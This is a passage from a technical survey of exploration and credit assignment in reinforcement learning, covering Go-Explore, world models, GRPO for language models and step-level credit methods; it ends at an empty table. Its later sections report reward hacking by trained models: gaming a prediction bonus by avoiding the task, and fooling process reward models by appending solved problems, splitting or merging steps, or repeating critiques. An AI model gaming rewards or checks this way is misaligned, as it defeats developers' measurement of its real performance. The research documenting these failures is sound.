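Go-Explore instead keeps an explicit list of the places it has reached. In *First return, then explore* (2020; published in *Nature* in 2021), the full account of the method, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues argue that earlier agents suffered from detachment and from a second problem, *derailment*. Most agents explore by adding random actions throughout an episode, including on the way back to a promising place. If the way back takes 100 actions, an agent acts randomly 5% of the time, and any random action ruins the attempt, the agent gets back only 0.6% of the time. Less randomness would help it return, but then it would barely explore once it arrived.

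Go-Explore separates the two activities:

1. Pick a state from an archive of saved states, favouring those it has seldom explored from.
2. Return to that state without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there with up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the movement has a direction.
4. Shrink each screen to a coarse greyscale picture, so that similar screens fall into the same *cell*. Save the state if its cell is new, or if this route to the cell scored higher or was shorter.

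The archive prevents detachment, and the clean return prevents derailment. The search resembles the systematic one for the lock with a warning light.

In the main version, the agent returns by reloading a saved state of the simulator, which a human player cannot do. This produces a list of actions that works only if the game behaves identically every time. A second phase therefore trains a policy to reproduce the best runs with sticky actions turned on.

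This version averaged 43,791 points, using 2 billion frames to explore and 10 billion to train the policy. Defining the cells by hand, using the explorer's position, the room, the level and the keys held, raised the average to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

| Method | Year | Score | Frames | Special help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | about 0 | 200 million | none |
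| Pseudo-counts | 2016 | 6,600 (one run) | 100 million | none |
| PPO, no bonus | 2018 | 2,497 | 1.97 billion | none |
| RND | 2018 | 8,152 | 1.97 billion | none |
| Never Give Up | 2020 | 10,400 | 35 billion | none |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 9,352 | over 5 billion | none |
| Go-Explore | 2020 | 43,791 | 12 billion | reloads saved states |
| Go-Explore, hand-made cells | 2020 | 1,731,645 | 11 billion | reloads saved states, human knowledge of the game |

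These scores don't reliably rank the methods, because Never Give Up and Agent57 played without sticky actions, which makes the game easier, and the amount of data varies by a factor of more than 100. In the last two rows, a few hand-picked features raised Go-Explore's score about 40-fold, a larger gap than between any two of the bonus methods.

Go-Explore does not need reloading. Ecoffet and colleagues trained a policy to walk back to saved cells, one cell at a time, and it averaged 97,728 points. That version still used the hand-made cells, so the main results include no score for Go-Explore with neither reloading nor hand-made cells.

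A better-controlled comparison used a simulated robot arm, which had to put an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only for succeeding. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a count-based bonus, using the same hand-made cells as Go-Explore, found no reward either and reached only a fraction of the cells. Go-Explore found successful runs for every shelf within 20 million frames, and its final policies succeeded in 99% of cases. Go-Explore and the count-based agent measured novelty in the same way, so the difference between them must come mostly from how they return to promising states. But Go-Explore, unlike the count-based agent, could reload those states, so the experiment doesn't show how well the approach would work on a physical robot.

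### Practising in a learned world model

The methods so far learn from actual play, and many need billions of frames. An agent with a world model can do much of its practice on predictions instead. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023, published in *Nature* in 2025) introduced DreamerV3, which alternates between three activities. It plays and records what happens. It trains a recurrent network to compress each observation into a state and to predict the next state and reward for any action. Then it trains its policy on rollouts that this network generates, while a critic network estimates the return from each predicted state.

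The best-known test is finding a diamond in Minecraft. A player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, mine and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe and then dig deep enough to find a diamond. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to do this from scratch, without recordings of human play, and it used the same settings as on more than 150 other tasks. The agent also received a reward for each new item along the way, which split one long search into a chain of shorter ones. Even so, *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 solves the diamond task only occasionally, and suggests poor long-term memory as a possible reason.

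A world model helps an agent make better use of each discovery, but an agent that has never left the first room of Montezuma's Revenge has no data for modeling the second. The model can still help with exploration, because the agent can look for actions whose outcomes the model predicts with low confidence and plan a route to where it can try them. A plain novelty bonus, by contrast, rewards the agent only after it has reached a new state.

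Dreamer 4, from *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), avoids most of the search by learning from human play. Its world model first trains on 20-frame-per-second recordings of contractors playing Minecraft. The developers then train a policy to imitate the players and improve it by reinforcement learning inside the world model. During the test, the agent receives prompts for one intermediate task after another.

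Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but found a diamond in only 0.7%, or about one in 40 of the episodes that produced an iron pickaxe. This shows that the last part of a long task can remain very hard even for an agent that has learned from recordings of people playing. Because those recordings already show what to do, the result is only weak evidence about exploration from nothing.

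### Judging which states are interesting

Novelty is a poor guide to what is worth exploring, since every frame of television static is new but none is useful. A better measure might be *learning progress*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. It rewards the agent for improving its predictions instead of for making errors, so static earns no reward because the agent's predictions of it never improve. But Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. The agent also has to spend time in a place before there is any progress to measure.

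A language model could supply a guess in advance. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) treats interestingness as a rule of thumb for how much more compactly the agent will be able to describe its experience once it has learned more, a quantity closely related to learning progress. The paper cites OMNI, an earlier method that relies on models of what humans find interesting.

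A language model could help Go-Explore choose which archived states to explore from. Suppose the agent has explored equally often from two states in the first room, one where the explorer holds the key and one where he stands on an empty ledge. Ranking states by that count gives both the same priority. A language model that has learned from text that keys open doors can pick the first. Ecoffet and colleagues had to encode the importance of keys in the cells by hand, and a language model might provide that kind of knowledge for games that no programmer has studied.

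The language model that rates states can also be wrong, as when language models mistook ARC-AGI-3's games for familiar ones. It is safer to let the ratings influence the order of the search and to keep a count-based bonus, so that the agent eventually explores from every state in the archive.

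## Exploration when language models are trained by reinforcement learning

An agent that starts without any training may need a novelty bonus to find its first reward. A pretrained language model often finds its first reward without a bonus, because its first guesses are already sensible. Developers therefore often train language models on the outcome alone. A program checks the final answer or runs the finished code, and returns pass or fail. The model explores only by picking each *token* (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. This works well on tasks the model already solves sometimes, but badly on tasks it almost never solves.

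### Learning from a group of attempts

A standard algorithm for this is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It repeats four steps:

1. Sample a group of rollouts for the same task.
2. Score each rollout 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
3. Calculate each rollout's *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group.
4. Adjust the weights to make the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.

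The formula for the advantage is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

PPO usually trains a second network to estimate the model's expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory. But as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO often needs far more samples per task because it compares each rollout only with the others in its group. It also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a successful rollout reinforces any mistakes it contains. The next section discusses this problem.

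Suppose one of eight rollouts succeeds. The group's mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. The update pushes the model strongly towards the success and slightly away from each failure. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, even if one attempt came close.

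If the model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success about 0.8% of the time, and an even chance of seeing one takes 693 attempts. Long tasks easily become this hard, for the same reason as the combination lock. If a task requires ten correct decisions and the model gets each one right half the time, its success rate is 1 in 1,024.

*DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups of attempts that all pass or all fail and samples other tasks until the batch is full. This was the last and largest of several changes that raised a model's score on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, from 30% to 50%, and it accounted for 8 of the 20 points. But this filtering saves computation by skipping tasks the model cannot yet do.

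Another remedy is to sample more attempts per task. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a small model that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps with 16 rollouts per task, and continued training it with 512. On the task with a one-in-1,000 chance of success, this would raise the chance of seeing at least one success from 1.6% to 40%. The model's mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 63.0 in 174 hours, while continuing with 16 rollouts left it at 62.0 after 134 hours. On a few benchmarks neither setting helped consistently, and the paper suggests that even 512 rollouts may be too few for some of the harder problems.

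### Why the attempts become alike

*Entropy* is the usual measure of how varied a model's choices are. It equals −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. It is 1.39 when four tokens are equally likely, but 0.17 when one has a probability of 97% and the other three 1% each. Entropy should fall somewhat in training, since a model that has learned the right step should be more certain of it. In *entropy collapse*, it falls so early that the rollouts in a group become nearly identical. They then tend to pass or fail together, and when they do, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

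Small groups of samples contribute to this. Liu and colleagues analyse a single simplified update and show that when a group's rewards are positive on balance, the update lowers the probability of unsampled tokens, whether correct or incorrect. A correct approach that the model uses 1% of the time is missing from 92% of groups of eight samples, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512.

Another cause is *clipping*, a limit that PPO and GRPO place on how far one round of training can move a token's probability, typically 20% up or down. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one round, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. At that pace, the rare token needs at least 22 rounds to reach 50%. *DAPO* raises only the upper limit, to 28%, which cuts this to 16 rounds. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that removing the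 upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) compared several other remedies. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, only delayed the collapse. An entropy term, which rewards the model for keeping its output varied, worked when the algorithm applied it only while entropy was below a target level, but the target needed tuning. A penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model also helped if the developers replaced the copy from time to time. The developers settled on this penalty together with a higher upper clipping limit.

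*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a more selective method, Clip-Cov, which skips the update for the small share of tokens where high probability and high advantage go together most strongly. Most of these are tokens that the model already favours and that training would make even more dominant.

But keeping entropy high does not guarantee good results. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy close to zero early in training and still reached 71.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A run with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, usually without stating a result. Nearly every rollout then failed, so most groups gave the model no signal to help it recover. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, likewise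 found that Clip-Cov slows collapse but does not always prevent it.

Token entropy also doesn't always reflect how varied a model's final answers are. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, measured a model from NVIDIA's ProRL project before and after training. Its average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, meaning it was less certain about each token on average. But the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, meaning it was more likely to reach the same answer across attempts.

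### Making a first success more likely

If the model almost never solves a task, the developer can make the task easier, for example by supplying the first part of a correct solution as a hint. With five of the ten decisions from the earlier example already made, the success rate rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 32, and the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one success rises from 0.8% to 22%. The developer can then shorten the hint as the model improves. This method requires a known solution, so it does not help with problems that nobody has solved.

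Another way is to start with easier tasks, as with the shorter combination locks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that the problems that most require new reasoning give no signal. Practice on parts of a task can greatly raise the success rate on the whole. If the model improves from 50% to 90% on each of the ten decisions, its success rate on the full task rises from about 0.1% (1 in 1,024) to 35%.

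Developers can also add a novelty bonus for solutions unlike the others in the group. The solutions then receive different rewards even when all of them fail, but this can recreate the noisy-television problem, because gibberish is always new. Giving the bonus only to correct solutions avoids that, but then it doesn't help a group with no correct solutions.

### Whether training adds abilities or only sharpens them

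Training on outcomes reinforces what the model already samples, so it may only make occasional successes more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To reduce the effect of luck, they sampled n attempts per problem, with n at least as large as k, and counted the c correct ones. The estimate for each problem is

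1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99%. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second, so its pass@1 is 45% and its pass@256 is 50%. The trained model is much more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt, but it solves fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each.

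Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models of up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model they trained with GRPO and tested on 821 competition problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
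| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the benefit while barely reducing coverage. The next 300 raised pass@1 by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4, so the loss seems to come more from training too long on the same problems than from reinforcement learning itself. On AIME 2024, another trained model solved 19 of the 23 problems its base model solved, and no others. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, raised pass@k at every k.

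*ProRL* (2025) argued the opposite, that prolonged training on varied tasks expands what a model can solve. According to Wu and colleagues, supporters of this view hold that the pattern Yue and colleagues found appears only in specialised domains where the base model was already well trained. *Scaling Up RL*, which used the same series of models, reports gains of 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles after about 16,000 GPU-hours. But it measured success on single attempts, which both sides expect training to improve. Part of the gain on puzzles also came from formatting, because the base model had been putting its answers where the checker did not detect them.

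Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on *ProRL*, tested its models question by question, allowing 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the base model had solved. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version succeeded 96% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzles, the first version stayed ahead of the base model even at the largest number of attempts tested. Prolonged training therefore expanded coverage in places but reduced it overall.

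The strongest new evidence that reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve comes from *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A non-trivial fraction became solvable during training, including on a held-out benchmark. The model also stopped solving some other problems, so the total can fall even while it gains new solutions. A lower pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new. The result is weaker evidence that the base model couldn't solve the newly solved problems, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average still has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

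On the other side, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves, because the model can settle on a wrong approach during training before a correct one appears in a group of sampled answers. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed models' output probabilities but not their internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors, which supports the sharpening view for arithmetic reasoning. In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* still described the question as debated.

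Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model gains new capabilities when it gets better at small sub-tasks and can combine them into solutions that the base model did not produce. The ten-decision task shows how this could happen without any single step being new. One side would call the rise in its success rate from 1 in 1,024 to 35% sharpening, because the base model would have succeeded with enough attempts. Either way, an agent that has only one attempt is much more likely to succeed.

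Pass@k cannot settle this, because it measures only what a model finds within a given number of attempts. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would solve every problem. With a large budget, a model can also succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems, and found valid reasoning on five of six problems for the base model and four of six for the trained one. Programs that must pass a set of tests are much harder to guess. Even then, a high pass@256 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the 256 attempts is right.

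Most of these tests used fairly small models that answered each question without feedback along the way. Yue and colleagues suggest that training in environments that respond to each action could give models experience they would not otherwise generate.

### Training an agent to explore

An agent can explore an interactive environment before starting its task, but a reward for finishing the task does not directly reward this exploration. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured exploration separately in *Look Before You Leap*. They extracted checkpoints, such as rooms to find, objects to examine and actions that work, from the program behind each environment. *Exploration checkpoint coverage* is the share of these checkpoints that the agent discovers. A program checks it by matching text, so no model has to judge the result.

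Each agent had up to 100 steps, no task, and an instruction to learn as much as it could. The agents explored three text worlds: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple experiments), and TextCraft (crafting items from hidden recipes). Each agent then summarised what it had found, and a fixed model, Qwen3-4B, attempted tasks with that summary in its prompt.

Ordinary GRPO training on tasks made the agents worse at exploring. Average coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. In one example, the trained agent looked around a bedroom once, said it was done, and wrote a summary full of general assumptions.

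Poor exploration could also be worse than none. Summaries from the original Qwen3-4B lowered task success by an average of 2.2 points. Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% of the checkpoints without this training, and its summaries raised task success by 8.6 points. Even an agent trained to explore produced summaries that lowered success when it was limited to 10 steps.

Ye and colleagues trained exploration by mixing one exploration rollout with every five task rollouts. They rewarded the exploration rollouts for coverage, using the same group-relative formula. Coverage is a fraction rather than a pass or fail, so the rollouts in a group will seldom all get the same score, which should largely avoid the all-failure problem. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average task success across the three worlds.

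| Training | Starts on the task at once | Explores first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploration training alone doubled task success, without any reward for finishing tasks. The agent trained on both exploration and tasks beat the task-only agent even when it didn't explore first, apparently because it reacted better to failure. In failed attempts, the rate of repeated actions was 24.9% for the agent with exploration training and 63.4% for the task-only agent. The agent with exploration training recovered from 20.1% of its errors, while the task-only agent recovered from none. In one episode, the task-only agent kept trying to cool a mug in the fridge without first walking there, until it ran out of steps.

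Exploring first added only 2.3 points for the agent with mixed training and took up to 100 extra steps, so most of the improvement came from the training. When the mix had five exploration rollouts for every task rollout, exploring first lowered success in ALFWorld from 79.5% to 73.2%.

The method needs a list of checkpoints from inside the simulator, which a developer would rarely have for a real website or office system. The agents were also trained and tested in the same three worlds. The closest test to an unfamiliar environment used altered ALFWorld houses, where Ye and colleagues moved objects, changed the conditions for using them or added lookalikes. The task-only agent's success dropped substantially in these houses, and success dropped least for the agent with mixed training when it explored first.

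## Dividing credit among the steps of a long task

Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to buy a cotton shirt from an online shop. At step 7 it picks a polyester shirt that looks the same, so it earns no reward even though every other step is correct. GRPO gives every step in a rollout the same advantage. If one of eight rollouts succeeded, each step in this failed rollout gets an advantage of about −0.38, and training discourages the 49 good steps along with the bad one.

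These errors average out over many rollouts, because good steps also appear in successful ones. Say the agent picks cotton half the time, and the shop then has the shirt in stock half the time. At each of the other 49 steps, the agent chooses between two equally good actions. Choosing cotton raises the average reward from 0 to 0.5. But with eight rollouts, split evenly between the two actions at each step, about ten of the 49 irrelevant choices will appear to make at least as much difference by luck, while with 200 rollouts, practically none will.

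Real tasks can be longer than this one. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) puts typical agent rollouts at 10 to over 100 turns. One software-engineering setup averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

Training on outcomes can improve an agent without improving its individual steps. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a coding task where unit tests can score the program after every step. During GRPO training, the reward for whole rollouts rose by 0.33, while the average score of single steps fell by 0.10. Given the same situation, the trained model chose better than the original only 47% of the time. When the researchers inserted an error just beforehand, it chose better 67% of the time. Training had mostly taught the model to recover from mistakes,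 which doesn't help if a mistake is irreversible.

### Older tools

*Temporal-difference learning* estimates the value V(s) of each state, meaning the return the agent can expect from there. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the agent calculates

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and moves V(s) a small fraction of δ up or down. The same number can serve as credit for the action. In the shirt example with γ = 1, accurate estimates give a value of 0.25 before step 7, 0.5 after choosing cotton and 0 after choosing polyester. The wrong choice therefore gets −0.25 immediately, 43 steps before the purchase fails, and the irrelevant choices get zero.

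Getting accurate estimates is difficult. If they all start at zero, the first success changes only the estimate for the last state before the reward, the second success changes the one before that, and so on. It takes about 50 successes along the same path to change the estimate for the first state. A variant called TD(λ) speeds this up by passing each δ back to earlier steps, with a weight that is multiplied by γλ at each step. At λ = 1, this is equivalent to waiting for the full return, which is called a Monte Carlo update. Most training methods for language models use Monte Carlo updates, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026).

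PPO uses a second network to estimate values, but this doesn't reliably help. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quotes earlier results on ALFWorld's household chores. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PPO scored 54.4% and GRPO scored 72.8%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO was slightly ahead, at 80.4% to 77.6%.

Discounting reduces the noise from unrelated later events, but it also shrinks the credit that step 7 deserves. If γ = 0.95, step 7 gets 11% of that credit.

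*Reward shaping* adds rewards along the way. A bonus of 0.5 for putting the right shirt in the basket could backfire, because the agent could earn it repeatedly by taking the shirt out and putting it back. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that an added reward cannot change which policy is best if it has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the *potential*, is any function of the state. When the agent adds up these rewards over an episode, with discounting, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. That total is the same whatever the agent does. In the shop, with γ = 1, a potential of 0.5 for having the shirt in the basket would pay 0.5 for putting it in and charge 0.5 for taking it out. If the potential equals the true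 value of each state, the shaped reward equals δ, so the agent gets accurate credit at every step.

*Hindsight relabelling*, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, changes the goal instead. The agent that bought polyester instead of cotton still showed how to buy a polyester shirt. The method stores a second copy of the rollout with buying a polyester shirt as the goal and recalculates the reward. Because the policy takes the goal as an input, practice on one goal can help with others. This gives an agent that always fails some successes to learn from, though it doesn't identify step 7 as the mistake. The method requires a way to check any result against any goal, and it helps less when the results the agent reaches by accident have little in common with the ones it needs.

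*Options* divide a task into subtasks. An option consists of a set of states where it may start, a policy to follow and a condition for stopping. If the agent buys the shirt with five options of ten steps each, a higher-level policy makes only five choices, so the final reward is divided among five decisions instead of 50. Someone or something still has to define the subtasks. In *HiPER* (2026), a language model sets its own subgoals and then carries them out. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) assigns credit by milestones and reports particularly large gains on ALFWorld tasks that involve two objects and so have more milestones.

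### A shaped reward that agents exploited

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) rewarded ALFWorld agents for predicting their next observation. The reward at each step was 0.1 times the change in their prediction accuracy since the previous step. These rewards could total at most 0.1 per episode, compared with 10 for completing the chore. Even so, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly and completing almost no chores, because they had learned to keep their surroundings predictable. This is the reverse of the noisy-television problem, where agents seek out what they cannot predict.

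The reward looks like potential-based shaping, but its potential depends on the agent's own predictions instead of the state of the environment, so the 1999 proof that such shaping preserves the optimal policy doesn't apply. GRPO made the problem much worse. When every rollout in a group fails, almost all the differences in reward between rollouts come from the prediction rewards, and dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies those differences even when they are tiny. Rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1, 2 and 3.

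Making the reward smaller therefore didn't help. Wang tried weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and success ended at 1% or lower each time. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level of agents with no prediction reward, but no version of the reward measurably beat its baseline. Other small bonuses that give failed groups something to learn from could cause the same problem if the agent can keep collecting them without making progress.

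### Process reward models

A *process reward model* is a network that scores each intermediate step. One way to turn its score into a reward, given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is

reward for step t = log(estimated probability that step t is correct)

A step gets −0.11 if the model assigns it a 90% probability of being correct, and −2.3 if the model assigns it 10%. A good process reward model would flag the polyester shirt at step 7.

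The main obstacle to giving feedback on every step is the cost of human labels. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes the best-known result, from Lightman and colleagues. On a set of mathematics problems, a reward model trained on feedback for every step did significantly better than one trained only on feedback for final answers, but it needed 800,000 human labels. Many later methods try to avoid this cost, for example by estimating a step's quality from how often the agent succeeds after it.

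Models in training also learn to exploit the scores. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes three ways this happened:

- Models appended an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The reward model graded that one instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test fell to nearly zero.
- When the average score per step counted towards the reward, models split simple operations into many trivial steps that were all correct.
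- Under another rule that divided the reward by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into a single step and scored one out of one.

The logarithmic formula could encourage the last of these too. Ten steps at 90% add up to −1.05, but the same work presented as one step at 90% gets −0.11. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained to write critiques learned to repeat the same critique, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The developers then had the scorer check for repeated arguments first. A model can still find new tricks that such fixes don't cover.

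Scoring an agent's steps is harder than scoring the steps of a proof, because a step's effect may depend on things the agent never saw. Zhang defines credit through an experiment. The experimenter restores the environment to its exact state before the step, tries the agent's action and an alternative, lets the same policy finish both attempts, and compares the average rewards. Without such an experiment, the record may not show whether a step helped or hurt. Suppose an agent pays by card in some rollouts and by voucher in others, for reasons that aren't recorded, and every purchase succeeds. Nobody can tell from the record whether the other payment method would have worked in the same situation. A process reward model's score is therefore only a prediction, and developers need to check it against experiments like Zhang's.

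### Five methods from 2026

Several methods from 2026 build on GiGPO, which Feng and colleagues published in 2025. GiGPO finds steps in different rollouts where the agent saw exactly the same observation, and compares how well those rollouts went from there. For example, when the task is to buy a cotton shirt and several rollouts reach the same page of shirts, choosing cotton will tend to score higher than choosing polyester. The usual tests are ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated shop with over 1.1 million products.

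**Hindsight credit (March).** Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, asks how well each action fits with the eventual success:

1. Calculate the ordinary GRPO advantage for a group of rollouts.
2. Add the successful outcome to the prompt, and have the model calculate how likely it would have been to take each action if it had known that outcome.
3. Divide each likelihood by the average for the rollout. A ratio above 1 marks an action that fits the success unusually well.
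4. Multiply the ratio by the discounted final reward, normalise the result across the group, and add it to the GRPO advantage.

The second step generates no new text, so it takes only 8.3% of the training time. On ALFWorld with a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO beat GRPO by 13.8 points but GiGPO by only 0.6, which is less than the variation between runs. HCAPO multiplies its ratios by the final reward, so they have no effect in a failed rollout, where that reward is zero. In the shirt example, it can give extra credit for choosing cotton in a successful rollout, but it cannot single out step 7 in a failed one.

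**An internal reward (April).** *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Guide, a method in which the agent judges its own progress as positive, neutral or negative before each action. The agent reads this judgment before acting, and training later counts it as a reward of +0.1, 0 or −0.1. Training ignores these rewards for the first 40 updates, raises them to full weight by update 50 and phases them out between updates 70 and 80.

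The timing matters because an untrained agent judges badly. On WebShop, a 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded 56.3% of the time with this schedule, 49.2% when it made judgments but got no reward for them, and 39.7% when the reward had full weight from the start. Plain GRPO reached 32.0%, so most of the gain came from having the agent read its own judgments.

Self-Guide judges each step but doesn't divide credit among them. It adds the judgments into a single total per rollout, so in a 50-step rollout, a negative judgment at step 7 lowers the advantage of every step. At full weight, 50 positive judgments would earn 5 points, while completing the task typically earns 1. Phasing out the judgment reward limits the incentive to collect positive judgments instead of finishing the task.

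**Mixing two kinds of credit (September).** *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which combines an advantage for the whole rollout with a GiGPO-style advantage for the step:

advantage = (1 − λ) × rollout advantage + λ × step advantage

λ = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1)

Here c measures how improbable the model's response was, compared with the average for that rollout. A typical response has c = 1, which gives the step advantage 75% of the weight. At c = 2, the step advantage gets all the weight. The idea is that an improbable response often comes at a point where the model could have acted differently, so the choice may matter more. When the developers resampled responses, pairs of responses led to different actions 18% of the time at high-scoring steps and 10% of the time at low-scoring ones.

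With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GACA scored 96.9% on ALFWorld, 24 points above a GRPO result quoted from the GiGPO paper. The developers' own run with only the rollout advantage scored 85.9%, so about 13 of those points did not come from dividing credit among steps. They trained for up to 300 updates, twice the usual 150, and reported the best checkpoint. Adapting the mixture added about 4 points over the best fixed mixture, which scored 93.1%, but this is based on one training run. Randomly reassigning the scores among a rollout's steps lowered the result to 88.5%, so it mattered which steps got which weights.

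**Credit from the agent's citations (October).** Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, designed their method for searches too long to fit in the model's context:

1. When the context fills up, the agent replaces its history with a summary that cites the turns with the most important evidence.
2. The algorithm matches similar cited turns across rollouts, such as searches that returned mostly the same documents.
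3. In a successful rollout, a cited turn gets extra credit. It gets more if at least two successful rollouts and no failed ones cite it, and no extra if a failed rollout also cites it.
4. In a failed rollout, a cited turn gets extra blame if at least two failed rollouts and no successful ones cite it.

Unlike HCAPO, Self-Credit can single out a mistake in a failed rollout, but only if the agent cites it. Uncited steps keep their ordinary share of the blame. Without the extra blame for repeated failures, accuracy with a 32-billion-parameter model fell from 47.0% to 34.9%, close to plain GRPO's 33.3%, and an 8-billion-parameter model learned to search excessively without settling on an answer.

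**Starting near the end (November).** Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, combine a form of credit assignment with a reverse curriculum, which resembles the shrinking hints from the previous section:

1. Restart the environment near the end of a successful reference rollout. Once the agent reliably succeeds from there, move the starting point a few steps back.
2. From each starting point, sample eight short openings, and then two completions from every distinct position that the openings reach.
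3. Give each opening credit according to the success rate from the position it reached, compared with the other openings. Compare each completion only with the other one from the same position.
4. Once the agent can solve most tasks from the real beginning, train from there with increasingly long openings, so that it also meets situations missing from the references.

If an opening ends just after step 7, the polyester shirt leads to no successes and the cotton one leads to some. The failure can therefore be attributed to the few steps in that opening. This is the closest of the five to Zhang's experiment, although two completions give only a rough estimate.

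On WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reverse stage alone reached 68.8%, compared with 56.8% for the quoted GRPO baseline. Adding the forward stage raised this to 74.7%, and adding the separate credit for openings and completions raised it to 80.2%. Just over half of the total improvement therefore seems to come from the easier starting points. The method needs a successful reference for every training task and an environment that it can restart from the middle, which rules out many real websites.

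### Whether the gains carry over to longer tasks

The table shows success rates for the five methods. BrowseComp-Plus tests agents on difficult questions that require searching a fixed collection of documents. Among the rival methods, HGPO refines GiGPO by also comparing the steps' histories, CRPS restarts from successful rollouts, and SUPO and ECHO train agents to condense their own history.

| Method | Test | Parameters | GRPO | Best other method | New method |
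|---|---|---|---|---|---|
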